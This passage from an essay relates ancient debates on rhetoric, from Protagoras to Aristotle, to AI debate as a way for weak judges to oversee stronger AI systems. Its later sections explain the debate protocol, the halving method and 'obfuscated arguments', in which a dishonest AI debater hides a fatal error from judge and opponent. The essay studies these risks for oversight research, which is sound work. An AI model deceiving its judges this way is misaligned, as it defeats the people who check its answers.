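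On this account, good speakers do for cities what doctors do for patients. Whatever a city thinks right is right for that city as long as it thinks so, but some of these opinions benefit it and others harm it. A wise speaker makes the beneficial ones seem right. So Protagoras can tell a good speaker from a bad one without an answer key, by whether the city is better off afterwards.

Socrates first objects that the theory refutes itself. Most people think Protagoras is wrong, and if every opinion is true, theirs is too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Protagoras could reply that his theory is false for them and still true for him. But if everyone is right about a private world of their own, no two people ever really disagree, and it is hard to see what a teacher of argument has to offer unless he can call some opinions better than others.

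Later in the dialogue, Socrates attacks that word too, with what seems to me the stronger objection. When a city passes a law for its own advantage, it is predicting that the law will benefit it, and cities often get such predictions wrong. If a patient expects a fever and the doctor does not, they cannot both be right. Socrates adds that Protagoras could hardly have charged such high fees without claiming to judge the future better than his pupils could.

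Once "better" depends partly on how things turn out, a speaker who says that a policy will help the city is either right or wrong, whatever the citizens think when they vote.

### Gorgias on why speech works

In the *Encomium of Helen* (from Sprague's 1972 collection), Gorgias considers four reasons why Helen might have gone to Troy: the gods, force, speech and love. He argues that speech would not affect people as it does if they remembered everything past, understood the present and foresaw the future. Since they cannot, on most subjects most people rely on opinion, which is "slippery and insecure".

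Plato's Socrates would agree with Gorgias that persuasion works on people who lack knowledge. But Socrates can point to a doctor who has the knowledge they lack, whereas nobody may have the knowledge for much of what Gorgias has in mind, such as the future.

Gorgias gives three examples of persuasion. Astronomers replace one opinion with another and make incredible things seem true. In a formal contest, a single speech that is skilfully written but untrue can sway a large crowd. When philosophers dispute, their quickness shows how easily belief changes. Two of these examples involve rivals, and the rivalry doesn't bring anyone closer to the truth in either. The example of the philosophers also suggests that a cleverer audience would not be much safer.

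Gorgias' other surviving speech is a defence for Palamedes, a Greek hero whom Odysseus falsely accused of treason. As Shaw points out, the audience knew from the legend that Palamedes was innocent and that the accusation succeeded anyway. Near the end, Palamedes tells the jurors that their decision would be easy if words could make the truth plain. Because words cannot do this, he asks them to take their time.

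Gorgias calls the *Helen* a diversion for himself, and Barnes, in *Gorgias on Speech and the Soul*, notes that its account of speech seems to contradict the one in Gorgias's *On Not Being*. Still, the *Helen* gives a reason for caution about the defence of two-sided argument, because audiences are easy to mislead when they are uncertain, which is also when debate is necessary.

### Isocrates on good judgment

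Isocrates (436–338 BC), who ran a famous school of speaking in Athens, was more hopeful. In his eighties he wrote the *Antidosis*, a defence speech for an imaginary trial. He holds there that human beings cannot have a science that tells them for certain what to do or say (271, trans. George Norlin, 1929). He therefore calls people wise if they can usually arrive at the best course by conjecture. Geometry and astronomy are exact, but he regards them as exercise for the mind, with no direct use in public affairs.

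Unlike Protagoras, Isocrates assumes that there is a best course of action and that good judgment usually finds it. He denies only that anyone can be certain of having found it.

He also rejects a sharp division between persuading and thinking. In a passage praising speech as the source of cities, laws and arts (253–257), Isocrates observes that people use the same arguments when they deliberate alone as when they address others. He adds that people call someone eloquent for speaking well to a crowd, and wise for debating skilfully in their own mind. Plato came close to this view when he had Socrates describe thinking as the soul's conversation with itself. But public speakers may have a great deal to gain from misleading their audience, which is not usually true of people deliberating alone.

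In *On the Peace* (also Norlin's translation), Isocrates argues that people making decisions as a group cannot judge the past or plan for the future unless they compare opposing speakers and listen to both without bias. He complains that the Athenians don't do this. He says they consult intelligent people about their private business, but prefer drunk speakers to sober ones on public business. The only people free to say what they like, he says, are the most reckless speakers in the assembly and the comic poets in the theatre. His defence of debate therefore depends on a fair-minded audience, which he did not think Athens had.

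Isocrates also disagreed with Plato about how wanting to persuade affects a speaker. Plato expected speakers to take on the crowd's faults, but Isocrates thought they would become more honourable, because audiences trust people with a good name and a speaker's life persuades more than his words. Isocrates taught rhetoric for fees, so he had a financial interest in this claim, but the mechanism is plausible where an audience knows the speaker and remembers how past advice turned out. A judge who sees only one transcript from an anonymous AI debater knows nothing about the debater's reputation.

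### The Mytilene debate

The most famous Athenian example of a second hearing dates from 427 BC. The city of Mytilene, on the island of Lesbos, had revolted against Athens and surrendered after a siege. Thucydides, in *The Peloponnesian War* (Richard Crawley's translation), reports that the Athenians voted in anger to kill all its adult men and enslave the women and children, and sent a ship with the order. The next day many Athenians thought the decision horribly cruel, and the authorities called another assembly (3.36–49).

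Cleon, who had proposed the massacre, spoke first. He said a city is better off with bad laws it keeps than with good laws it does not enforce, and that anyone who argued for mercy must be showing off or taking bribes. He blamed the citizens for treating debates as entertainment and behaving "more like the audience of a rhetorician than the council of a city".

Diodotus answered him that haste and anger were the worst enemies of good advice. Only a fool or someone with a personal stake would deny that words should guide action, since people have no other way to deal with an uncertain future. He set aside the question of guilt and argued from Athens' interests. Rebels always expected to succeed, he said, so the death penalty did not deter them. If surrender brought death anyway, a rebel city would hold out to the end, and Athens would pay for a long siege and capture a ruined city that could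 not pay tribute. The common people in the allied cities were friendly to Athens, but would stop being so if Athens killed them along with the nobles who had started the revolt.

Diodotus narrowly won on a show of hands. A second ship set out about a day and a night behind the first. Its crew ate at the oars and slept in turns, while the first crew did not hurry because their errand was so grim. The second ship arrived just after the Athenian commander had read the order, in time to stop him from carrying it out. On Cleon's motion, the Athenians still executed more than a thousand men whom they held responsible for the revolt.

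The night's delay probably did at least as much good as the speeches. Thucydides mentions that Diodotus had also spoken against the massacre at the first assembly, so the Athenians had heard an opposing argument before they voted for it. By the second meeting their mood had changed, and most of them wanted a chance to reconsider before Cleon or Diodotus stood up. Since the vote was still close, the debate may even have won some people back to Cleon.

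The two speakers also disagreed about a fact. Cleon said that the whole population had joined the revolt, because the common people could have come over to Athens and did not. Diodotus said that the common people had nothing to do with it, and that they surrendered the town of their own accord as soon as they got weapons. Both men argued from how the people had behaved, and neither calls a witness in the speeches as Thucydides gives them, though envoys from Mytilene were in the city. Nobody knows how closely Thucydides' versions follow what the men said.

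The most awkward passage for a defender of debate comes from Diodotus himself (3.43). He complains that Athenians suspect anyone who gives good advice of having a corrupt motive. Honest advice is therefore as suspect as bad, he says, and both the best adviser and the worst have to lie to be believed.

Diodotus may have been lying as he spoke. The assembly had met because people were horrified by the order, yet he insisted that he was not asking for pity and cared only about what was useful to Athens. Perhaps he meant it, or perhaps he thought the massacre was wrong and had worked out that Cleon's audience would accept mercy only if the argument for it sounded hard-headed. His listeners could not tell which, and he had just told them that good advisers lie.

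An AI debater with the correct answer could face the same pressure if its judge distrusts careful, qualified statements. Its arguments could then become less honest even while the verdicts were accurate, and a developer who tracked only how often the right side won would not notice.

### Carneades and Cicero

In 155 BC Athens sent three philosophers to Rome to ask for relief from a fine. They included Critolaus, the critic of rhetoric, and Carneades, the head of Plato's Academy, which had by then turned to scepticism and denied that people could be certain of anything. Carneades is said to have praised justice in a speech one day and argued against it the next. The main source is Cicero's *Republic*, written about a century later, and much of the relevant part survives only through the Christian writer Lactantius.

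In the second speech, Carneades argued that justice and good sense conflict. If the Romans wanted to be just, he said, they would have to give back everything they had conquered and return to living in huts. A shipwrecked man who sees someone weaker holding on to a plank can save himself only by pushing him off, which would be sensible but unjust. Lactantius says that Carneades wanted to show that the defenders of justice had no secure arguments for it, and that he did not despise justice itself.

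The elder Cato, a senator famous for his strict morals, wanted the philosophers out of Rome quickly. According to Pliny, he said it was hard to tell where the truth lay when Carneades was arguing. This is the usual worry about Seneca's version of Protagoras, that a good enough speaker can make both sides look equally strong and leave the audience unable to choose between them.

Carneades had an account of how to act without certainty. Sextus Empiricus, a later sceptic, illustrates it with a man who sees a coil of rope in a dark room and takes it for a snake. He jumps over it, then looks back and sees that it isn't moving. That suggests a rope, but snakes also keep still in cold weather, so he prods it with a stick. At each step he looks for anything that counts against his impression, and he checks more carefully when more is at stake. He never becomes certain, but he has a much better reason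 to pick up the rope than he had at first.

An opponent in a debate does some of this checking for the judge by looking for whatever counts against the other side's claim. Cicero, a courtroom advocate and follower of the Academy, says in the *Academica* (2.7–8) that the Academics argue both sides to draw out something true or as close as possible to the truth. He thinks this leaves them freer than members of other schools, who commit to a teacher's doctrines before they can judge them. In *De oratore* (3.80), he has the orator Crassus say that the perfect speaker would be able to argue both sides of every question and would also have practical experience of public speaking.

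Cicero wanted the inquirer to hear both cases and then decide for himself, without either side having to win a vote. In the *Republic* he reversed Carneades' order, so that the attack on justice comes first and the defence second. Someone who arranges a debate can evidently favour one side through the order of the speeches, without changing any of the arguments.

### What makes a verdict mistaken?

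If the Athenians were wrong to order the massacre, a defender of two-sided argument needs to say what they were wrong about. The writers above give different answers.

Protagoras would judge the decision by whether it was good for the city. That test works for a predicted fever, because people can see whether the fever comes. But Athens saw only what happened after it spared most of the Mytileneans. Six years later it killed the men of Scione, another rebel city, though the two cases differed too much to show who had been right about deterrence. People also can't tell from outcomes whether killing the Mytileneans would have been unjust, which is what had troubled the Athenians overnight. AI debaters will face moral questions of this kind too.

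A verdict could also count as mistaken, whatever its outcome, if the judges would abandon it after hearing more, as the Athenians abandoned their first vote. This resembles the rule that ends an AI debate once no further statement would change the judge's mind. But the second vote was so close that a third assembly might have sided with Cleon again, and stopping after the second vote would not by itself make it correct.

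A verdict can also be stable because nobody attacks the assumption it depends on. Cleon raised the possibility that Athens had no right to rule Mytilene only to say that it should rule anyway, and Diodotus had no reason to pursue the matter in front of citizens who lived off the empire. An opponent exposes errors when doing so helps win the vote, so mistakes that both speakers and the audience share can survive any number of rounds. Two copies of one AI model probably share many such mistakes.

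Cicero's answer avoids these difficulties because he thinks truths exist whether or not anyone can recognize them for certain, so a verdict is mistaken when it is false. Augustine, who had been drawn to Academic scepticism before he became a Christian, objected to the idea of approaching the truth without knowing it. He compared the Academics to a man who says that a son looks like his father but has never met the father.

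The objection is less damaging than it sounds. A detective can reasonably prefer one suspect without having seen the crime, as long as the same kind of evidence has pointed to the right person in cases that ended in proof. Cicero needs a similar record of questions that people argued on both sides and later found the answer to. AI researchers can build one by running debates on questions with known answers. They then have to decide how far a judge's success on those questions is evidence of success in a case like Mytilene, where nobody will ever be able to check the answer.

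## Aristotle's reply: truth has the advantage if it is well argued

Aristotle spent twenty years at Plato's Academy, from 367 BC, and knew the attack on rhetoric in the *Gorgias*. He answered it in his lectures on public speaking, the *Rhetoric* (W. Rhys Roberts's translation), where he claims that true and just things naturally tend to win against their opposites. If judges decide wrongly, he blames the people who spoke for the right side.

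Anyone who trains AI systems by debate relies on something like this claim. But Aristotle attached conditions to it, and scholars still disagree about how strong a claim he intended.

### Why truth needs rhetoric

Aristotle begins by calling rhetoric the counterpart of dialectic. Plato's Socrates had called it the counterpart of cookery, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002) suggests that Plato's students may have heard the opening as a provocation or a joke. Socrates had also denied that rhetoric is an art, because speakers could not explain why it works, but Aristotle thinks they can. Everyone sometimes has to defend a claim or accuse somebody, and some people do it well, by luck or through practice. Anyone can study why they succeed, and Aristotle calls this kind of study an art.

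Aristotle thinks the existing handbooks contain hardly any of the art of rhetoric. They explain how to stir up pity, anger and prejudice, but leave out argument, which he considers the substance of persuasion. He compares making a juror angry to warping a carpenter's ruler before using it. The comparison suits AI training because a developer measures debaters by the judge's verdicts, and a debater that appeals to the judge's feelings distorts that measurement.

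Aristotle argues that people use the same ability to recognize what is true and what resembles the truth, and that they have enough natural instinct for the truth to reach it most of the time (1355a). He also thinks that what is true and just is naturally stronger than its opposite, so he blames wrong verdicts on bad advocacy. For him, rhetoric is useful because it supplies the skill that the true side's advocates lacked.

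He then grants Plato that even a speaker with the most exact knowledge will find some audiences hard to convince, because passing on knowledge means teaching, and there are people nobody can teach. Plato's Socrates had said much the same about juries and concluded that speakers leave them with mere belief. Aristotle concludes that the speaker should start from beliefs the audience already holds.

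### The enthymeme

The speaker does this with an enthymeme, a deductive argument fitted to a public audience. The speaker starts from something the listeners already accept and shows that the conclusion follows from it. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that if even the gods do not know everything, human beings hardly can.

An enthymeme should have few steps. To show that Dorieus won a crown, Aristotle says, it is enough to say that he won at the Olympic games, because everybody knows that the prize there is a crown. Many readers have therefore thought that an enthymeme is by definition a syllogism with a missing premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this because Aristotle is giving advice about choosing premises, and an enthymeme with too many steps is still an enthymeme, though a bad one.

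The advice matters because a speaker can go wrong in two ways (1357a). If the speaker starts from a premise that the audience doubts, they won't accept the conclusion. If the speaker first proves the premise, and then whatever that proof depends on, the argument becomes too long for untrained listeners to follow. This limits which truths have an advantage, since a true answer that takes forty steps to defend may do worse before a jury than a false one that takes two.

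Most enthymemes also leave room for doubt. A fever is a sure sign of illness, so an opponent can deny that someone has a fever but not that a fever means they are ill. Fast breathing is a weaker sign of fever, because people also breathe fast for other reasons. Aristotle thinks public debates mostly depend on the weaker kind of argument, since people deliberate about things that could turn out either way.

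### Character and emotion

Speakers can also persuade by seeming trustworthy or by stirring the listeners' emotions. Aristotle says a speaker's character may be almost the most effective means of persuasion, especially where opinions are divided and nobody can be certain. Listeners trust someone who seems sensible, good and well disposed towards them.

Isocrates also thought that character persuades, but he meant the speaker's life and reputation. Aristotle counts only the impression of character that the speech itself creates. Even an anonymous AI debater can create that impression, whichever answer it defends.

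Aristotle's acceptance of emotional appeals might seem to contradict his earlier complaint about warping the ruler. Some older scholars explained this by supposing that he wrote the two chapters at different times in his life, or that someone else wrote one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports a simpler explanation, that he objected to handbook writers who taught little besides emotional appeals and relied on ready-made ones unrelated to the case.

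Aristotle's own method does connect emotion to the facts of the case. He defines anger as a painful desire for revenge after an undeserved slight, so a speaker who wants to anger the jurors has to convince them that someone was slighted and didn't deserve it. This is probably easier if the slight really happened. But a jury that wrongly believes in the slight will be just as angry, so emotion helps the true side only as far as the evidence does.

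### Arguing both sides

Aristotle agrees with the sophists that a speaker should be able to argue either side of a question, because this helps the speaker see the facts clearly and refute an opponent who argues unfairly. But he adds in parentheses that one must not persuade people of what is bad. George Kennedy, in the notes to his translation, Aristotle's *On Rhetoric* (2007), calls this remark an important response to Plato, and observes that Aristotle never repeats it where he gives practical advice.

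Some of Aristotle's practical advice is hard to reconcile with this. In a passage on speeches of praise (1367b), he tells speakers to treat a person's lucky accidents as if they were deliberate, because many similar actions look like a sign of virtue. Dow (2014), in *Proof-Reading Aristotle's Rhetoric*, imagines a speaker who praises Helen's compassion and mentions her many visits to sick people in hospital, knowing that she made several of them to collect debts. Dow points out that the listeners reason well, since frequent visits to the sick are good grounds for thinking someone compassionate. But because nobody told them about the debts, they reach a conclusion that the evidence does not really support. An opponent who knew about the debts could correct the mistake in one sentence.

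AI debate goes further than Aristotle's parenthesis allows. He wanted the speaker to study the false case to defeat it, but in debate training one system argues for it in earnest and is rewarded if the judge believes it. The developer has a good excuse, since perhaps nobody knows in advance which case is false.

Aristotle also answers the complaint that rhetoric is dangerous. People can misuse every good thing except virtue, he says, and the most useful things, such as strength, wealth and generalship, do the most harm when misused. The sophist and the honest dialectician are equally able to tell a real proof from an apparent one, but the sophist chooses to use the apparent one (1355b). If this is right, a developer cannot make a debater honest by leaving out the skills of deception, because a debater needs the same skills to expose a deceptive opponent.

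### The conditions

Aristotle never lists the conditions under which truth has its advantage, but he mentions them at various points in the first two chapters.

| Condition | His reason | In AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| The true side has a skilled speaker | When truth loses, its own speakers are at fault (1355a) | The debater with the correct answer argues about as well as its opponent |
| Speakers keep to the point | Anger, envy and pity warp the judge (1354a) | Nothing but evidence about the answer affects the verdict |
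| The judge has no personal stake in who wins | Friendship, hatred and self-interest hide the truth (1354b) | The judge gains nothing by choosing one answer over the other |
| Arguments are short and start from accepted beliefs | Untrained listeners cannot follow a long chain (1357a) | The correct answer has a defence that this particular judge can follow |

Aristotle thinks a judge's stake in the outcome can make their judgment worse or better. He wants the law to settle as much as possible beforehand, because jurors and members of the assembly let their likes and interests affect their decisions. But he thinks the assembly is harder to distract than a jury, since its members are deciding their own affairs and have no patience for irrelevant talk. Jurors, who are deciding other people's affairs, listen for their own satisfaction and "surrender themselves to the disputants instead of judging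 between them".

The best judge would therefore have no stake in which side wins, but would lose something by getting the answer wrong. Someone paid by the hour to judge AI debates has no stake in the winner, but probably loses nothing by a wrong verdict unless somebody later checks it.

Aristotle did not expect real audiences to meet all these conditions. At the start of Book III he says that speakers ought in fairness to fight their case with the bare facts, without trying to delight anyone, but that delivery and style still affect the result "owing to the defects of our hearers" (1404a). He compares public life to the theatre of his day, where actors now counted for more than poets. He adds that nobody uses fine language to teach geometry. A written debate between AI systems has no vocal delivery, but both sides can still use fine language.

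### What "naturally stronger" means

Translators disagree about how clearly Aristotle blames the speakers when truth loses. In Roberts's version, the defeat of truth "must be due to the speakers themselves". In Kennedy's translation, truth and justice lose to their opposites when judges go wrong, and this deserves censure, but whose fault it is is less clear. The difference depends on a small mark in the Greek that shows whether a word starts with an *h* sound. Roberts's version makes better sense of the argument. If truth loses because its speakers argue badly, better speaking should help, but the mere fact that it lost to falsehood would be no reason to study rhetoric.

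Thorp (2012), in *Aristotle's Rhetorodicy*, complains that commentators have written pages about this mark but hardly any on the claim about truth, which he considers Aristotle's great answer to Plato. Plato demanded that speakers know the truth before they try to persuade anyone. But if truth tends to win, people who do not know the answer can hold a debate to find it.

Aristotle is most naturally read as describing a tendency that allows for exceptions. Dow thinks the claim depends on optimism about human nature, which might have been different. Good reasoning from a false belief can easily lead to another false belief, so speakers who help citizens reason from their existing beliefs will benefit the city only if most of those beliefs are true, as Aristotle thought they were.

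Aristotle may instead be making a claim about proof. A little later in the chapter, he says that the facts do not support both sides equally well, because what is true and better is easier to prove (1355a). The French translator Médéric Dufour has him say only that such things are better suited to syllogisms. A crowd might ignore an excellent syllogism, so truth could be stronger in this sense and still lose most of the time. But Aristotle adds in the same sentence that true things are easier to believe, so he must have meant more.

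He may also have been describing an ideal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the scholars Jürgen Sprute and Eckart Schütrumpf think that the first chapter is about rhetoric in a well-ordered city and the second is about rhetoric as people actually practised it. If so, Aristotle's claim that truth has the advantage might also be about the well-ordered city, where the law keeps speakers to the point. This would explain why he sounds so much gloomier about audiences in Book III. But this reading doesn't fit well with his blaming the speakers, because even an excellent speaker might lose in a badly run court.

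The tendency reading fits the text best, and ease of proof partly explains the tendency. To explain the rest, Thorp suggests that Aristotle was thinking of contests, in which each side's criticism teaches the audience more about the matter. He also points out that the questions people debate in public, about what to do and what is just, do not have exact answers. Debating them can at best show what seems true, and people have to act on that.

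Thorp ends by warning that Aristotle may have slipped from thinking that a debate will discover what is likely true to thinking that it will likely discover the truth. A jury that hears excellent speeches about misleading evidence may correctly conclude that the defendant is probably guilty, even if the defendant is innocent. The second idea follows from the first only if what seems true after a good debate usually is true.

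### Does proof persuade people most?

A related dispute concerns a line in the first chapter (1355a5–6), which Dow translates as "We are convinced most of all whenever we take something to have been demonstrated". Christof Rapp, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on the *Rhetoric*, thinks Aristotle recommends proof because it is the most effective way to persuade. Dow (2024), in *Pistis and Apodeixis*, thinks Aristotle is saying that proof gives people the most secure grounds for belief.

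Dow has three arguments. The first is that, on Rapp's reading, Aristotle makes a doubtful claim that he does not seem to have believed. Aristotle calls character almost the most powerful means of persuasion, and in the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that people with mere opinions can be as sure of them as others are of what they know.

Dow's second argument concerns the conclusion Aristotle draws from the line, that every *pistis* (whatever a speaker offers to convince people) is a kind of demonstration. Even if demonstrations worked best, the other things that work would not have to be demonstrations too. But if being convinced means thinking one has good grounds, then whatever convinces people must at least look like good grounds, and a demonstration is the clearest example.

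The third argument depends on the meaning of *kyriōtaton*, a word Aristotle applies to the enthymeme and, a page or so later, to character. If it means "most powerful" both times, he comes close to contradicting himself. Dow suggests that Aristotle is instead calling the enthymeme the means of persuasion that most deserves the name of proof.

The first and third arguments are the strongest, because they rely on what Aristotle says elsewhere. The second shows only that Aristotle's argument is bad on Rapp's reading, and Aristotle could have made a bad argument.

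If Dow is right, this line is not evidence that good arguments win, and the claim that truth has the advantage has to rest on Aristotle's remarks about human nature and the facts. But Rapp's reading would not support that claim much either, because Aristotle says people are convinced when they *take* something to have been demonstrated, and a fallacy nobody notices has the same effect as a proof.

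The dispute matters more for what a speaker should be doing. On Dow's view, Aristotelian rhetoric is the skill of helping citizens to judge well while making the case for one side. Dow contrasts Aristotle's speaker, who wants the judge to succeed, with a bowler in cricket, who wants the batsman to fail. An AI debater rewarded only for winning the verdict is in the bowler's position whenever it argues for the wrong answer, because it can win only if the judge makes a mistake.

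### Has Aristotle answered Plato?

Plato claims that people who lack knowledge cannot tell which speaker has it. Aristotle replies that people have a sufficient instinct for the truth. He states this in these chapters without arguing for it, so it begs the question as a reply to Plato.

Aristotle has a better answer available, because he limits rhetoric to matters we deliberate about "without arts or systems to guide us" (1357a). Medicine is an art, so a choice between treatments would fall outside rhetoric's scope. Citizens deciding whether to go to war have no such art to guide them, and their own beliefs about their city and its neighbours are some of the best evidence there is. It is reasonable to think that these beliefs are mostly true and that true conclusions are easier to draw from them than false ones.

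This argument defends the assembly fairly well, but it helps AI debate much less, because a judge who knows far less than the debaters is more like Plato's patient than Aristotle's citizen. The judge may have few beliefs about a difficult piece of engineering, or wrong ones. Aristotle's argument would then apply only as far as the debaters could connect the answer to things the judge does know. In his works on dialectic, Aristotle takes up the separate question of whether someone without expertise can test those who have it.

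Blaming the speakers also makes Aristotle's claim hard to test. He can credit truth's natural strength when it wins and blame bad arguing when it loses, so no verdict can count against him unless the speaking can be judged separately from the result. He had no good way to do that, since an Athenian trial happened once, with different people on each side. Researchers can have the same AI model argue the true side of a question and then the false side, before the same kind of judge, and count how often each side wins.

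### When the wrong side has the better speaker

Aristotle taught rhetoric because he expected liars to win when they were the better speakers, so the fact that they often win doesn't refute his claim. But he never says how large the advantage of truth is. In chess, White wins somewhat more often than Black when the players are equal, but this doesn't help a beginner playing White against a grandmaster. The advantage of truth could also be real but too small to make up for a large difference in skill.

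Aristotle himself describes tricks that can overcome truth's advantage. One belongs to Corax, an early teacher of rhetoric. A weak man accused of assault says he was unlikely to attack anyone. A strong man says he was also unlikely to do it, because he knew everyone would suspect him. The second argument only looks like the first, and it is the kind Aristotle has in mind when he condemns Protagoras' promise about the weaker argument.

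Another trick is harder to counter because it uses a true statement (II.25). An accuser usually has to argue from what happens most of the time. The defendant can always answer that it does not happen every time, and the jurors then tend to think that the accusation is improbable or that they have no right to decide. Aristotle calls this a mistake, since their job is to decide what is likely. Because of this mistake, a correct accuser can lose to an objection that applies to almost every argument in court. A judge of AI debates who made the same mistake would reject well-supported answers whenever the opponent showed that they were not certain.

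In both cases Aristotle's remedy is a speaker who can explain the trick to the judges. Everett Lee Hunt, whom Thorp credits as one of the few to notice the claim about truth, therefore thought in 1925 that truth's natural superiority would increase if everyone used rhetoric. As speakers became more equal, judges would decide more cases on the facts. This is relevant to AI debate because two copies of one model are about as equal as speakers can be.

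But equal speakers can both be bad or both be brilliant, and Aristotle does not say whether truth does better as both improve. Better speakers find more of the evidence and explain more of each other's tricks, but they also invent tricks that take longer to explain, and listeners can still follow only a few steps of an argument.

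## The theoretical case for AI debate

Irving and colleagues expect truth to do better as both debaters improve. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, as they claim, a debater facing an equally strong opponent should learn that lying loses. They hope that both debaters will end up telling the truth as convincingly as they can and looking for details the other has missed. Neither could then win more often by changing only its own strategy, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

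They support this hope with a theoretical argument, which explains how a judge could settle questions far beyond the judge's own ability.

### One path through the argument

Suppose a beginner at the board game Go asks AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any human, for the best move in a position. The beginner cannot tell whether the answer is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can play the best reply it can find, the first copy can answer that, and so on until the game ends. The beginner then only has to count the score.

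Whether the first move was good depends on a huge tree of possible continuations, and the beginner has seen only one path through it. That path is good evidence about the rest because two strong players chose it. If the first move had a refutation, the second copy would probably have played it.

A debate follows one path through the possible objections and replies in the same way. For this to work, a debater whose argument is shown to be flawed on that path must lose the whole debate, even if their other points still stand. In competitive debating, by contrast, debaters lose marks for leaving any of their opponent's arguments unanswered. Irving and colleagues worry that judges will find their rule unnatural. A judge persuaded by one point may go on believing it after the opponent has shown that another was misleading.

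The rule also seems harsh on arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence. They suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak one only if the debater has overstated it.

In this design, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so no debater has to defend a falsehood. In experiments, though, researchers usually assign the sides.

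### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues make the argument more precise using complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. They replace the human judge with a fast algorithm, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. How much this judge can settle depends on the help it gets.

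| What the judge has to go on | What it can settle | Name of the class |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | Problems it can solve quickly by itself | P |
| One proposed solution or proof | Problems whose solutions it can check quickly, such as a completed sudoku | NP |
| A debate between perfect players, with more rounds for larger questions | Problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time | PSPACE |

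PSPACE contains everything in NP and, most computer scientists believe, a great deal more. Examples include playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns and counting exactly the primes below some huge number. Even the fastest counting method the three researchers knew of would take the judge far too long to repeat. But in a debate, the judge would only have to add and subtract some numbers and check whether a single number is prime.

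The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge that never makes mistakes, so "AI Safety via Debate" offers it only as an analogy. No real AI system will solve every problem in PSPACE. But the result suggests that a weak judge need not limit a strong system.

### Ten halvings

The method behind the prime-counting example works for any long calculation. Suppose Alice defends the result of a 1,024-step calculation in which she made one mistake, at step 700. Bob has done the calculation correctly and disputes her result. The judge has no time to check every step, so Alice has to give her figure after step 512. Bob had the same figure, so the mistake must come later. Alice then gives her figure after step 768. Bob's is different, so the mistake must lie between steps 513 and 768.

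Each question halves the number of steps in dispute, from 1,024 to 512, then 256, and so on. After ten halvings, Alice and Bob agree on the figure after step 699 and disagree on the figure after step 700. The judge computes only step 700 and sees that Alice is wrong.

Alice cannot hide a wrong result by lying about a midpoint. If she gives the true figure, the later half must contain a mistake, and if she gives a false one, the earlier half must. Bob can therefore always pick a half with a mistake in it. But if Alice's calculation is correct, both halves are always correct, and Bob loses when the judge checks the one step left.

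*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little of a debate the judge needs to read. It proves that if a circuit with 1,024 logic gates can compute the answer, the judge can decide correctly after looking at 13 bits or fewer. Doubling the number of gates raises that limit by only one bit.

### An answer to Plato

Socrates told Ion that recognizing who speaks well on a subject takes knowledge of the subject. The halving example shows how a judge might do without that knowledge if the opponent supplies it. The judge could not have found Alice's mistake, but Bob could, and the judge then only had to check one step.

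If Alice is right and wins, the judge has checked only one step and takes the other 1,023 on trust. The judge is rather like the jurors in the *Theaetetus*, who have a true opinion without knowledge. But the judge has a better reason for that opinion than the jurors had, because Bob wanted to win and would have challenged any false step.

Under these rules, Plato's doctor could break his dispute with the cook into smaller and smaller disputes until he reached something the children could see for themselves. This would help only if such a thing existed and the children were willing to look at it. Irving and colleagues have the same worry about adults, who tend to judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. The three researchers think debate works only if judges are above some threshold of competence, and they don't know whether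 people are.

They also imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never studied. The debaters might narrow the dispute to a single inference, which the judge could check by its form without knowing what the terms mean. The researchers expect this to make readers uneasy, and it should, because Clark and Bringsjord's argument for capital punishment also looks logical, and many people would accept it.

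Aristotle thought truth has an advantage under certain conditions, and the design builds in some of them. If both debaters are copies of one model, the one arguing for the truth is as skilled as its opponent. Narrowing the dispute keeps the final argument short and leaves less room for irrelevant appeals. But the theory assumes that the judge has no stake in who wins and judges the last step correctly.

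Aristotle also thought that people have an instinct for the truth, but the halving method hardly relies on one. It relies on the fact that an argument for a false conclusion must contain a mistake, while an argument for a true one need not. This is close to Dufour's version of Aristotle, in which true things are better suited to proof. If Alice argues for a false conclusion, she loses as long as Bob can find her mistake.

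### Obfuscated arguments

Bob could find the mistake in the calculation because he could work out the right figure for every midpoint. In *Debate update* (2020), the AI researchers Barnes and Christiano described "obfuscated arguments", in which an honest debater cannot find the mistake this way. In their tests with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

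Someone multiplies two large primes to make a number more than 600 digits long. Alice claims the number is prime. Bob runs a standard test, which quickly shows that it is not prime but does not reveal its factors. Alice argues that the number has no factor below some figure X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. To identify the false one reliably, and to keep doing so as the ranges shrink, he would have to find a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

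Alice does not know where the factors are either, but she doesn't need to. She can divide again whichever range Bob challenges, and the judge will almost certainly end up checking a number that is not a factor, so Bob loses the debate even though he was right.

The honest debater can insist that there must be an error somewhere. But a dishonest debater could say the same about a long, sound argument, much as Aristotle's defendant answers every accusation by saying it is not certain. The judge sees nearly the same thing in both cases: a complicated argument, no error in the steps anyone has checked, and two debaters who disagree about whether to trust the rest.

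Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain that finding a factor is much harder than finding a mistake in the proof behind the test, so Bob's failure to find a factor means little. They worried more about the physics questions they had been using, on things like icebergs and a ball on a string, because they could construct an obfuscated argument for every one.

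Their recipe starts with a false answer. The debater picks a further claim that would support the answer and has about an even chance of being true, even though the answer is false. The debater defends this claim, then repeats the process many times. Eventually the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

Debaters who knew more physics might find more of the errors. But experts often know an answer from long experience rather than from an argument a layperson could follow. When Alice breaks a false argument into simple steps, an expert may be sure it is wrong and still not know which step to attack. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking parts of it at random would probably expose any error, either because the argument is short or because it could be wrong only if it had many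 flaws.

### Prover–estimator debate

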